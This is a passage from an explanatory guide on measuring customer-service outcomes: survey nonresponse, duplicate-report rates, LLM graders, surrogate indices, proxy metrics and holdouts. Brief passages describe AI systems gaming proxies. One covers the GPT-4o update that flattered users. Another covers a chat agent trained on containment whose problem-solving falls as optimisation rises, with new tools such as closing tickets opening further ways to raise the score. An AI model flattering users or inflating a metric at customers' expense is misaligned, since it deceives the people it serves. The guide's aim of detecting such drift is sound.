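The raw average of the 120 replies is (40 × 4 + 80 × 2)/120 = 2.67. The weighted average is (40 × 20 × 4 + 80 × 2.5 × 2)/1,000 = 3.6, which is correct. The silent customers were happier than the ones who replied, so the firm had underestimated satisfaction.

Weighting works only if, within each group, people who reply are as satisfied as people who don't. This condition is called "missing at random", a confusing name because replies can still be far more common in one group than another. Suppose the 800 delivery customers are really 400 who would say 5, of whom 2% reply, and 400 who would say 3, of whom 8% reply. The true average across all customers is still 3.6 and the firm still receives 40 replies from the delivery group, but those replies now average 3.4, so the weighted average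 is (800 × 3.4 + 200 × 2)/1,000 = 3.12. The firm could not detect the error from the reply rates, because the group's overall rate is 5% in both cases.

Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021), in *Selection in Surveys*, linked a labour market survey to administrative records for the whole population, so they could compare people who took part with people who didn't. The two groups had very different outcomes, even after correcting for observable characteristics. A firm that knows only a customer's postcode and reason for contact should expect some differences between customers who respond and those who don't to remain after it corrects for those characteristics.

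One proposed test is to offer randomly chosen people different payments for answering. Suppose that 5% of delivery customers reply without payment, with an average score of 3.4, and 15% reply for $10, with an average of 3.8. The extra 10% must then average (0.15 × 3.8 − 0.05 × 3.4)/0.10 = 4.0. Since the customers who needed payment are happier than those who didn't, weighting by reason for contact isn't enough. The test assumes that the money changes who answers but not what they say, and a customer who has just received $10 may give a more generous score. It also provides no scores for the 85% who don't reply even when offered $10.

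### Bounds that assume almost nothing

A firm can refuse to guess and work out how wrong its average could be. In the Alibaba experiment that Wang and colleagues analysed, customers rated 17% of chats, with an average of 3.57. If every unrated chat deserved a 1, the true average would be

0.17 × 3.57 + 0.83 × 1 = 1.44

and if every one deserved a 5, it would be

0.17 × 3.57 + 0.83 × 5 = 4.76

So the average for all chats is between about 1.4 and 4.8, assuming only that customers who didn't rate would have used the same scale. The width of this range is the unrated share times the length of the scale, 0.83 × 4 = 3.3 points, and another million chats with the same response rate would not narrow it.

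The range is hard to dispute but usually too wide to act on. It is more useful to start with a claim about the overall average and calculate what the unrated chats would have to average for it to be true. If a manager wants to claim an overall average of at least 3.5, the unrated chats must average at least 3.49, almost as high as the 3.57 for rated chats. Colleagues can then discuss whether that is likely, which is more useful than debating the precision of the rated average.

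A few phone calls can also narrow the bounds. In the earlier survey, where 200 of 1,000 people answered, the range without any calls is 1.6 to 4.8. If the firm phones 100 of the others and reaches 60, the share of customers whose views are unknown falls to 32%, and the range shrinks to between 2.7 and 4.0, before allowing for sampling error.

### Learning from duplicate reports

When several people can run into the same fault, a firm can estimate how readily they report it without surveying them. Liu and colleagues developed the method for their study of New York's street trees. A low count of reports may mean that there are few fallen branches or that there are many that nobody reports. Once one person has reported a branch, the city knows it exists and can use the rate at which other people report the same branch to estimate how readily residents of that area report problems.

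In the model, reports about an existing incident arrive independently at a steady average rate λ (a Poisson process). The city starts a clock at the first report and stops it when an inspector or repair crew arrives, or after a fixed period such as 100 days. Then

λ = further reports ÷ total days on the clock

and the average delay before somebody first reports an incident is 1/λ. The first report doesn't count, because every incident in the records has one. The choice of when to stop matters too: a clock that always stopped just before the second report would record no further reports anywhere.

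A phone company could use this method for network faults. Suppose two districts each have 100 reported faults. District A produces 50 further reports over a combined 500 days of observation, so the reporting rate λ is 0.1 a day and the average reporting delay is 10 days. District B produces 20 over 800 days, so λ is 0.025 a day and the delay is 40 days. If unreported faults clear up by themselves after 30 days, the chance that a fault is never recorded is e^(−30λ), which is 5% in A and 47% in B. The 100 reported faults therefore represent about 105 actual faults in A and 189 in B.

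Liu and colleagues estimated how long problems with New York's street trees go unreported, starting from 223,416 requests made between mid-2017 and mid-2020. Illegal tree damage typically goes unreported for about 16 days in Manhattan and 31 in Queens, and problems with roots, sewers and pavements for about 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. The delay in Queens is about twice as long for both types of problem, and for hazards, because the model gives each borough a single multiplier, so these are not separate findings for each type. In a comparison of smaller areas, downtown Manhattan reported at about three times the rate of Queens. Areas that were denser, richer or whiter, or that had more graduates, reported faster. The number of reported incidents per tree was, if anything, slightly lower in areas that reported faster, so it would have been a poor guide to which areas were under-reporting.

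The researchers could check their predictions against Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit the city on 4 August 2020, because they knew roughly when its damage had occurred. When they sorted incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the groups' average predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88. For individual incidents, the correlation was only 0.20. The method can show that one district reports more slowly than another, but it can't determine when a particular branch broke.

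The method also needs people to report independently and somebody to record which reports concern the same incident. Liu and colleagues used anonymised caller details to remove repeat reports by the same person. They suggest that the method would suit software bugs but not private problems such as bed bugs in a flat. For a business, it could work for a broken checkout page but not for one customer's wrong bill. However, λ depends on how many people encounter the fault as well as how willing each of them is to report it, so a busy checkout page will have a high λ even if most of its users never report the fault.

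For private problems, a firm needs some other record of who was affected, such as Raval's lists of fraud victims. Without one, it can predict problems from equipment data and look for places with many predicted faults but few complaints, as Kontokosta and colleagues did with heating. However, a fault that was predicted but never happened will then look like a real one that nobody reported.

### Reading conversations that nobody escalated

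A firm can draw a random sample of the chats that ended without a transfer and have someone check whether each customer's problem was solved. The reviewer needs the account records as well as the transcript to catch errors like the one in the Taobao refund case. If the problem was solved in 60% of 200 sampled chats, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. The firm can also have two people judge some of the same chats to see whether they agree on what "solved" means.

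Reading conversations also identifies customers who left before an agent answered. *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) describes customers who typically type a question while queuing for a human agent, then give up and leave the window open. The agent eventually answers, nobody replies, and the system records the customer as served. Across 17 companies, the share of conversations that fitted this pattern ranged from 3% to 70% and averaged 22%. These figures are upper limits, because some customers who didn't reply had read the answer and were happy with it.

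To separate the two, Castellanos and colleagues trained a program on the text of conversations at an American telecoms company. Of these conversations, 24.4% were ambiguous, and the program classified about half of those as abandoned. That half accounted for 12.6% of all conversations and 71.3% of the customers who abandoned the queue. A company that counted only people who closed the window would have missed these customers.

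A transcript can't show what happened after the chat. Some customers get a good answer but can't follow it, and others get a useless one but find the solution elsewhere. The reviewer should mark the outcome of these chats as unknown, and the firm can phone a few of the customers to find out.

### Calling people who have left

To include people who have left, the firm should sample from everyone who was a customer on a past date instead of from today's list. Suppose it had 10,000 customers on 1 January and 500 of them had left by 1 April. It phones 100 people who left and 100 who stayed, and asks each whether they had a problem the firm never solved. If 40% of those who left and 10% of those who stayed say yes, the estimated share for the original 10,000 is 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 10% = 11.5%. A survey of current customers would have found 10%.

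The overall figure barely changes because few people left, but the comparison between 40% and 10% is useful. If the firm had phoned only leavers, it couldn't have known whether 40% was unusual. The calls still don't prove that unsolved problems made people leave, and some leavers may say "it was too expensive" because that is easy to tell a stranger. Leavers also have little reason to pick up, and the angriest may be the hardest to reach, so the firm should report how many people it failed to contact and calculate bounds that account for them.

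### What automated grading can add

A language model can grade every transcript for a few cents each, including those of customers who never left a rating. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, had GPT-4.1 estimate satisfaction for all 8,880 support contacts that a consumer-goods company handled in one month. Only 6% of the customers had given a rating. The model's average estimate was 3.62 for those customers and 2.91 for the rest, so the survey probably overstated satisfaction.

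The size of that gap is much less certain. Where customers had rated their chats, the model's scores correlated with theirs at 0.65, but nobody checked its scores for the silent customers, who were the reason for using it. Hong and Potteiger also work for a company whose platform does this kind of analysis. They read the 39 chats in which the model overestimated the customer's rating by at least two points. In 23 of them, the assistant had been fluent and courteous but had not finished what the customer needed.

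*What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026), a second study from the same company, covers 70,450 support chats at a fundraising platform and uses a newer model, GPT-5.4. The model flagged only 31% of the chats that customers had rated 3 or lower. It tended to miss polite people. For example, it predicted a 4 from a donor who had been charged twice and got no refund, but the donor gave a 1. The model correctly predicted whether a rating would be favourable 91% of the time, but a program that predicted a favourable rating for every chat would have done as well.

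Still, 51% of the chats the model flagged had low ratings, compared with 9% of rated chats overall. A reviewer would therefore find over five times as many low-rated chats by reading flagged chats as by reading the same number of random ones. But reviewers can't use the flagged chats to estimate how common dissatisfaction is, because the model selected them and missed most of the unhappy customers.

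A metric that matched people's satisfaction ratings more closely would not necessarily be better at showing whether customers' problems were solved. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), three people rated 150 conversations between AI agents and simulated customers. Satisfaction scores from two language models correlated with the panel's at about 0.83 and 0.85. But the agent had failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the conversations the panel rated as satisfying, nearly the same as the 57.3% failure rate for the whole sample, so the satisfaction ratings did not indicate whether the task had been completed. A grader that could also see the customer's goal and the agent's actions did better on a larger set of conversations, where 20% of those it accepted were failures, compared with 40.2% overall.

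A grader's accuracy also depends on the question it is given. In *LLM-Rubric* (2025), a model asked directly how satisfied a user was did worse than guessing the average every time. Asking it narrower questions and calibrating its answers to human judges brought its typical error down to about half that of the constant guess. People also differ in what satisfies them. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of only 0.13 to 0.21 between generic graders and users' own ratings of individual replies. The correlation rose to 0.36 when the grader had the user's past ratings and conversations, but a firm rarely has past ratings from its silent customers.

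If a firm does use a grader, it can correct the total with a sample that people have checked. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a method called prediction-powered inference:

corrected share = grader's share for all chats − grader's average error in the checked sample

Suppose the grader marks 57% of all chats as solved. In a random sample of 200, it also marks 57% as solved, but people who check those chats find that only 45% were. The grader overstates the solved share by 12 points in the sample, so the corrected share for all chats is 45%.

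The automated grades may add very little to this estimate. The 200 human checks alone would give a margin of error of 6.9 points. Adding a grader that recognises 90% of solved problems and 70% of unsolved ones would reduce it only to about 6.1 points, even with unlimited transcripts. A grader that is right 95% of the time on both would reduce it to 3.1 points, which is worth paying for. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 human labels for such corrections, but with the weaker grader 15 labels would leave a margin of more than 20 points.

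The firm must draw the checked sample from all chats, including silent customers' ones. If it checks only rated chats, the correction carries over whatever is peculiar about people who leave ratings. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, offer a formula that tolerates a sample with the wrong mix of solved and unsolved problems:

corrected share = (grader's share + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

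Here q₁ and q₀ are the shares of solved and unsolved problems that the grader identifies correctly. In the example, the formula gives (0.57 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 45% again. The margin of error is wider, about 9 points with 200 labels, which is worse than ignoring the grader. The formula also fails if silent customers are harder to grade than the others, which seems likely when many of them politely gave up.

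### Where to start on a small budget

A firm with little money should begin with its own records. It can work out the reply rate for each group of customers and the bounds on its average rating in an afternoon, and these figures may be enough to stop a bad decision. If it already logs duplicate reports of shared faults, it can also estimate reporting rates for almost nothing.

Next, someone should read a random sample of 200 chats that ended without a transfer. At five minutes each and $30 an hour, this costs about $500. This review should come before any survey because it doesn't depend on customers' cooperation and often finds faults that the firm can fix the same week.

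The firm should spend the next $1,500 on about 100 phone calls, split between silent customers and people who have left. So few calls give only a rough estimate for each group, but they can reveal a large gap and give a first indication of whether weighting is safe. If silent customers with billing disputes give much the same answers as those who replied to the survey, the firm can weight its ordinary survey replies and repeat the calls after a major change to the service; otherwise, it should keep phoning.

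Automated grading can wait, because grading 50,000 transcripts at three cents each also costs $1,500, and the firm first needs the 200 human judgements to check whether the grades are any good. A large survey with randomised payments comes last, when the firm faces a decision expensive enough to justify it, such as replacing most of its support staff.

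## Testing whether a metric still tracks the goal

A firm that has measured its goal directly, even for a few hundred customers, can check whether its everyday metric moves with that goal. The easiest check is to compare customers, for example by seeing whether people who open an app every week are more likely to renew their subscriptions. A link between the two would show that the same people tend to do both, but not whether getting people to open the app more often would increase renewals.

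### When the metric rises and the goal falls

Suppose a company tests daily notifications in its subscription app. It wants customers to renew, but renewals take months, so it tracks how many people open the app each week. The table compares what 1,000 typical customers would do with and without the notifications.

| Customers | Number | Open the app without notifications | Open it with them | Renewals without | Renewals with |
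|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 400 | Yes | Yes | 360 (90%) | 344 (86%) |
| Open it only if notified | 100 | No | Yes | 60 (60%) | 56 (56%) |
| Never open it | 500 | No | No | 300 (60%) | 280 (56%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 500 | 720 | 680 |

Before the test, 90% of people who open the app renew, compared with 60% of everyone else. With notifications, 500 people open the app and 500 don't, so an analyst who applied those rates would forecast 450 + 300 = 750 renewals. The true number is 680. Among customers who get notifications, opening the app still correlates with renewal, but the rates have fallen to 80% for those who open it and 56% for the rest.

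A change can raise a proxy that is positively related to the goal and still harm the goal, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a case from medicine. Patients with irregular heart rhythms were more likely to die of heart disease, and regulators approved a drug because it reduced those rhythms. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

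In the app example, opening the app and renewing are linked because keen customers do both, so persuading other customers to open it does not increase renewals. That alone would have left renewals at 720. But the notifications also annoy people, and this annoyance lowers the renewal rate by 4 percentage points in every group without affecting the metric.

The paradox can also arise when a change improves the metric overall but worsens it among the people whose outcomes depend on it. For example, opening the app might make no difference to whether 800 long-standing customers renew, but make 200 new customers 50 percentage points more likely to renew. If a redesign gets 80 more long-standing customers to open the app but stops 20 new ones from doing so, the number of customers who open it rises by 60, while the firm loses 10 renewals on average.

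*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions, proposed by VanderWeele, that correspond to these three problems. Might the change harm the goal by a route that bypasses the metric? Might something else explain why the metric and the goal go together? Might the people whose metric the change moves be different from those whose metric affects the goal? If the answer to all three is "probably not", the metric is a safer guide. Answering them takes judgement but little effort, and in this case the ordinary experience of muting an app would have been enough to answer the first.

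### Forecasting the goal from early signals

One early signal may miss much of what a change does, so the economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed combining many of them into a surrogate index. A firm first fits a model that predicts the eventual outcome from the early signals, using older data that contains both. It then applies the model to every customer in a new A/B test and compares the average prediction for the two versions. *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) also describes a reverse method, which learns from the experiment how treatment relates to the early signals and uses that relationship to estimate who was probably treated in the older data.

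*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind the forecast. Assignment to the versions must be random, or as good as random. Once the firm knows a customer's early signals and background, knowing which version they got must add nothing to the prediction (surrogacy). The signals must also predict the outcome in the new test just as they did in the older data (comparability). An index based only on app opens would wrongly forecast a gain of 3 points from the notifications, because annoyance breaks the surrogacy assumption. Adding a second signal, such as whether people mute the app, might correct the forecast, but only if the older data include people who muted it.

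Netflix has tested a simple form of the index. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, used 14 days of data to forecast effects over 63 days for 1,098 versions. The forecast and the full measurement led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Of the changes Netflix would have launched based on the forecast, 79% were significantly beneficial at 63 days and none were significantly harmful. Netflix would have launched 65% of all the beneficial changes this way.

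The 95% is less impressive than it looks. About 79% of the full measurements showed no significant effect, so a rule that always predicted this would have been right 79% of the time. The index also used early values of the same metric it was forecasting, and the first 14 days were part of the 63-day average. That makes agreement easier than it would be between, say, clicks and renewals. Still, missing a third of the good changes may be acceptable. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a firm would need about 53% more two-week tests to make up for the misses, and shortening its tests from two months to two weeks could allow up to four times as many.

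*Targeting for long-term outcomes* used a subscription experiment to compare an index with revenue 18 months later. After the first month, the index's estimates of the average effect were indistinguishable from the actual effects. Targeting customers by raw revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy.

Chen (2026) reports less reassuring evidence in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, which used an email marketing experiment with 64,000 customers. Chen hid some of their purchases at random and tried to recover the effect of the emails. The surrogate index was off by 24.9%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7.2% of the time. A statistical check for such errors detected a problem in just 11% of trials, though it did detect the problem in another experiment with 14 million users. A firm of ordinary size can therefore have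 a badly wrong index that passes the check.

Chen recommends using the outcomes that have already arrived to correct the forecast, a relative of the method for correcting automated grades:

estimated effect = effect among customers with known outcomes + λ × (forecast effect for everyone − forecast effect for those same customers)

The weight λ depends on how useful the forecasts are. Suppose renewals have fallen by 3 points among the customers whose outcomes are known, while the index forecasts a rise of 4 points for those customers and 3 points for all customers. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is −3 + 0.5 × (3 − 4) = −3.5 points. The index has the wrong sign, but most of its error cancels out. This works only if early customers resemble later ones and enough outcomes are known. With 30,000 users and very few purchases, the 95% intervals contained the right answer only 85% of the time.

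### Comparing effects across past experiments

A firm that has run many A/B tests can check a metric without modelling individual customers. For each past test, it can plot the change's effect on the short-term metric against its effect on the long-term goal. If changes that raised the metric also tended to raise the goal, the metric is probably useful for judging similar changes.

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the goal:

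quality = r / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true effects on the proxy)

Here r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the goal. Suppose metric A has r = 0.9 but its noise variance is eight times the variance of its true effects, while metric B has r = 0.5 and its noise variance is a quarter of the variance of its true effects. Their qualities are 0.30 and 0.45, so B is the better choice. In a test with 16 times as many users, the noise variance of each metric falls to a sixteenth, the qualities become 0.73 and 0.50, and A becomes the better choice.

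Estimating r is harder than it sounds, because both effects come from the same people. If chance puts slightly more enthusiastic users in one half of a test, clicks and renewals will both look higher there, even if the change did nothing. A synthetic example from Tripuraneni and colleagues shows how far this can mislead. True effects have a variance of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.2. The noise has a variance of 0.02 and a correlation of 0.7. The measured effects then have a correlation of

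(0.01 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.7) / (0.01 + 0.02) = 0.53

If the true correlation were −0.5, as it might be for changes that make headlines more misleading, the measured correlation would still be +0.3. Running more tests of the same size would not correct this error, because each test has its own shared noise.

A firm can correct for this by subtracting the noise before calculating the correlation. It can estimate the noise well because it knows how much the two metrics vary together among its users. In the example, subtracting the noise leaves a covariance of 0.016 − 0.014 = 0.002 and variances of 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01, which gives the true correlation of 0.2. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, used this method on 96 comparisons at Netflix. The apparent slope between a short-term and a long-term metric was about 50% steeper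 when they cut each test to one million people than when they kept 15 million. The correction typically removed about 63% of the bias.

Tripuraneni and colleagues instead fitted a statistical model that treats each measured effect as a true effect plus noise of known size. They applied it to 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system at Google and combined three metrics, with weights that depended on the size of the test. On tests not used to fit the model, the combination had a quality of 0.302, a small improvement on 0.279 for an older method and 0.258 for the best single metric. If effects are normally distributed around zero, a quality of 0.302 means that the proxy points in the right direction about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Many of the mistakes would be about changes that have little effect on the goal.

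The same assumptions determine how large a proxy gain must be before harm to the goal becomes unlikely. If the proxy's measured effect is z standard deviations above zero and its quality is ρ, the true effect on the goal, in units of its usual spread, has a mean of ρz and a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). With ρ = 0.5, a gain of two standard deviations leaves a 12% chance that the change harmed the goal, and z must reach 2.85 before that chance falls below 5%. With ρ = 0.9, a gain of 0.8 standard deviations brings it below 5%.

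In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, Chou (2026) simulated changes that had no effect on the goal and counted how often a firm would launch them because the proxy had risen. These false positives became more common as tests grew, because a larger test more reliably detects a tiny real rise in clicks, even when that rise is irrelevant to the goal.

Chou proposes giving the goal more weight as tests get larger. In 15 Netflix tests, where clicks were the proxy and plays the goal, the best rule used clicks alone below about two million people per version. It gave plays 48% of the weight at five million and about 90% at 25 million. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) compares whole decision rules on past tests, checking each rule on data that was not used to choose it. Netflix adopted a new rule after this method showed that the rule would have increased the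 total gains from a sample of past tests by about 33%.

All these methods assume that the next change will resemble earlier ones. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. They warned against using an index learned from notification tests to judge ranking tests. One participant described how a team might notice that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, then send everybody a notification every seven days, which would break the relationship found in the old tests. Firms also tend to stop tests early when the effects are very large, so their long-run records contain few examples of the big gains that an optimising system searches for.

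### Two studies of scores for chat agents

Two studies tested whether a score for a chat agent's replies predicts what customers later do. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) built a tool at Meta to predict which changes to an AI assistant would raise engagement before any user saw them. A model uses the assistant's replies to 4,832 stored conversations to estimate how likely each user is to start another session within six hours. A formula then combines the average score with three other facts about the new version, such as whether it is in a higher or lower capability tier than the current one, to predict the change in engagement over a seven-day A/B test.

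The researchers held the formula fixed and checked its predictions against 113 later comparisons from eight A/B tests. F1 is an accuracy measure that penalises both wrong calls and missed effects.

| Comparisons | Number | Predicted effects | Significant effects in the A/B tests | Correct predictions | F1 | F1 for the model's score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 113 | 75 | 68 | 58 | 81.1% | 34.3% |
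| Different capability tiers | 35 | 33 | 35 | 33 | 97.1% | 3.0% |
| Same tier | 78 | 42 | 33 | 25 | 66.7% | 63.0% |

The full formula never predicted a rise where the A/B test found a significant fall, or the reverse. The model's score alone made this kind of error 31 times, always when the two versions came from different tiers. Most of the improvement therefore came from knowing the tier, and the 3.7-point gain within a tier could be due to chance. But the tool is mainly used to choose between training checkpoints or between system prompts, and these comparisons mostly involve versions from the same tier. Within a tier, 17 of the tool's 42 predicted effects were not significant in the A/B test.

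Li and colleagues state that engagement "is not user welfare". A user may return within six hours because the assistant helped or because it didn't, and the tool counts both as successes. They make no claims about subgroups, since they did not split the data by language, region or type of user. They warn that the tool could screen out a version that helps a small group but barely changes the total. They chose how to analyse the results after the outcomes were known. They recommend using the tool only to decide which versions to test first, and using A/B tests and human review to decide what to launch.

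The matchmaking study by Chen and colleagues, which linked sales to drawing out needs and good pacing but not to memory, shows how easily a small validation can mislead. In the main sample of 60 conversations, all handled by people, those that ended in a sale had higher average quality scores than those that did not (2.82 against 2.46). The pilot of 14 conversations had shown the reverse, with averages of 2.48 for conversations that ended in a sale and 2.70 for the rest. But all three pilot sales involved human staff, whom the team had picked from completed deals, and none of the ten AI conversations led to a sale.

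In that sample, each extra point for pacing was associated with about three times the odds of a sale, after controlling for conversation length. Giving pacing 40% of the total weight and memory none raised the overall score's correlation with sales from 0.27 to 0.35. But training an agent to pace itself better might not increase sales, because a customer who already wants to buy makes any salesperson's pacing look good. A sale also isn't necessarily a success for the customer. In one set of successful sales conversations, half of the customers later showed a loss of trust, and 43% mentioned a refund. Sales may therefore be another proxy, rather than a reliable test of whether a firm's metric tracks its goal.

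### Keeping some customers on the old version

The most direct live test is a long-term holdout, a randomly chosen group that keeps the old version for months or years after everyone else switches. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, but that even a few such experiments can show whether a fast metric is trustworthy.

Most participants in their workshop thought that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. Published evidence mostly supports this view, and Microsoft found no test in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. The exceptions tend to occur where a firm might expect trouble, such as pricing, aggressive charging in games and content quality. When Facebook stopped demoting clickbait and ad-heavy pages for a random group of users, their activity was higher after one month but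 lower after two years. YouTube demoted videos that it classed as "trashy". Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but had recovered after three months and later exceeded that of the holdout group.

The size of an effect changes over time more often than its sign does. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If it follows a simple exponential curve, a one-week test measures only 15% of the final effect (1 − 2^(−7/30)), and a three-month holdout measures 87%. Effects can also shrink. A notification badge at Pinterest raised daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run.

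A holdout is only as informative as the outcome the firm measures in it. Almost all of these examples show only that early activity predicts later activity, not that users benefit. A support firm should use its holdout to find out whether problems were solved, by reviewing chats and phoning customers in both groups, including those who have left. It should also keep the two versions fixed if it can. Many holdouts compare an old product with one that engineers keep updating, so the result reflects dozens of changes at once. Because a holdout leaves some customers without an improvement for months, the group should be no larger than the calculation requires.

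### Small groups and light users

A metric can track the goal on average but fail for some customers. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues extend the measures of surrogate-paradox risk to separate groups of patients, because a metric that was safe in one population may be riskier in another with a different mix of people. A firm should at least compare the effects on its metric and its goal for each group it might be serving badly, such as new customers, speakers of a minority language and people with complex problems.

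The test should also split customers by how much they used the product before the test rather than during it, because the change being tested may move people from one group to another. Short tests also miss many light users. Somebody who visits every day will appear in a seven-day test, while somebody with a one-in-30 chance of visiting on any day has only a 21% chance of appearing. If these two kinds of customer are equally common, daily users make up 83% of the people in the test.

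The difficulty is numbers. By the standard formula that Chou also uses, a test needs

n = (z + 0.84)² × 2 × variance / effect²

people per version for an 80% chance of detecting a given effect. For the usual 5% significance level, z is 1.96. If a bot solves 60% of problems, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The next table applies this to a group that makes up 5% of customers.

| Effect on the share of problems solved | People needed from the group, per version | Customers needed in the whole test, per version |
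|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 380 | 7,500 |
| 5 points | 1,500 | 30,000 |
| 2 points | 9,400 | 188,000 |
| 1 point | 37,600 | 753,000 |

The last column assumes that the test draws customers at random. A firm needs far fewer customers if it deliberately includes more of the small group, then gives its members less weight in the overall average. If the outcome comes from a survey that only 10% answer, the firm has to survey ten times as many people, and the 90% who don't answer may still differ from those who do.

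Checking many groups creates false alarms. With 20 independent groups and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Applying a threshold of 0.25% to each group keeps the overall risk near 5%, but it raises the critical z value to 3.02 and the sample needed to detect a 2-point effect from 9,400 to about 17,900. A firm that names two or three groups in advance needs a much smaller correction.

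A finding of "no significant harm" in a small group is often weak evidence that a new bot is harmless. With 500 people per version, the margin of error for the difference is about 6 percentage points, so even if the test measures no difference, the new bot could be solving 54% of the group's problems instead of 60%. The firm should report the margin of error with the result. If it cannot recruit enough people, reading 50 of the group's chats will at least reveal gross failures, such as a bot that answers in the wrong language.

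### Measuring the goal as pressure rises

Past experiments mostly involve modest changes, so they cannot show where a metric stops tracking the goal under heavier optimisation. A firm can find out by saving several versions of a system as training continues, giving each to a random sample of customers and measuring the goal for each version. For example, it could do this with a chat agent that it is training to raise containment.

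| Version | Containment rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65% | 52% |
| First | 72% | 58% |
| Second | 78% | 61% |
| Third | 84% | 60% |
| Fourth | 90% | 53% |

Every comparison up to the second version would have supported containment as a target. The fourth version has the best containment but solves barely more problems than the untrained agent. A team can run the same test on a feed by increasing the weight on clicks in steps, or on a system that writes many answers and sends the highest-scoring one by raising the number of answers from 4 to 16 to 64.

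Finding the exact peak would take a lot of reviewing. By the formula above, reviewers would have to check about 600 chats per version to distinguish 61% from 53%, but about 37,600 to distinguish 61% from 60%. The firm doesn't need that precision. If it can't tell the second and third versions apart, it should deploy the second, which was optimised less strongly for the metric.

The firm must keep the reviewers' judgements out of the agent's training, or they will become another target. It should also repeat the test whenever it gives the agent new powers, such as closing tickets, because these can give the agent new ways to raise containment.

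## Designing an objective that covers more people and outcomes

A firm whose metric has stopped tracking its goal can add more outcomes to the objective, give more weight to the customers it serves worst, or optimise less aggressively. All three have drawbacks, and none protects customers the firm has no data on, so it still has to collect data on its silent customers first.

### Weighted sums

The simplest way to cover several outcomes is to give each one a weight and add them up, as recommendation feeds do when they rank posts. The ratio between two weights is an exchange rate, because it sets how much of one outcome the system will give up for another. Take three of the designs from the example of 100 support contacts, and score each as

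problems solved at first attempt − c × transfers to staff

| Design | Solved | Transfers | Score if c = 0.5 | Score if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 61 | 20 | 51 | 41 |
| Firm hides the transfer button | 53 | 10 | 48 | 43 |
| Bot offers a person to customers who are stuck | 69 | 30 | 54 | 39 |

Offering a person scores best when c is 0.5, and hiding the button scores best when c is 1. The best option changes at 0.8 because staff solve 80% of the problems they receive. A manager who set c to 1 because it was a round number would have unknowingly chosen to hide the button.

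An outcome with a large weight may still have little effect on training if it is hard to improve. Suppose solved problems have three times the weight of thumbs-up ratings, and a round of training can raise either the solved share by 2 points or the thumbs-up share by 10. The solved problems would add 6 to the score and the ratings would add 10, so training will favour the ratings. Something like this may have happened with the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

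Nobody knows the right weights for a weighted sum, as critics point out, but leaving an outcome out gives it a weight of zero, which is no less arbitrary. Managers will probably give better answers if someone shows them a table like the one above and asks which row they want, instead of asking for c directly.

### Limits and what they cost

A firm can instead maximise its target while keeping other outcomes within limits, usually called guardrails:

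maximise savings, subject to repeat contacts ≤ r

Suppose a bot handles x% of a firm's contacts. For every 100 contacts, the firm saves 8x − 0.05x² dollars, because the last few are the hardest to automate, and x²/400 customers have to come back. With no limit, the firm automates 80% of contacts and saves $320, and 16 customers come back.

To find the best choice under a limit, the firm maximises

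savings − λ × (repeat contacts − r)

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. It is the price of the limit, meaning the extra savings the firm would make if it allowed one more repeat contact. At the best x, one more point of automation must save exactly as much as λ charges for the repeat contacts it causes, so 8 − 0.1x = λ × x/200.

| Limit on repeat contacts | Contacts automated | Savings | Price of the limit (λ) |
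|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | $320 | $0 |
| 9 | 60% | $300 | $6.67 |
| 4 | 40% | $240 | $20 |
| 1 | 20% | $140 | $60 |

The limit of 20 costs the firm nothing because it would stay under that limit anyway. *Personal-Agent Mediated Recommendation with Cross-Platform User History* (2026) applies the same rule to a recommender, where the multiplier is zero whenever the best unrestricted choice already satisfies the limit. The price also helps a firm spot a bad limit. If a repeat contact does about $20 of harm to the customer and the firm together, a limit of 4 is about right, and with a limit of 1 the firm gives up $60 to avoid $20 of harm.

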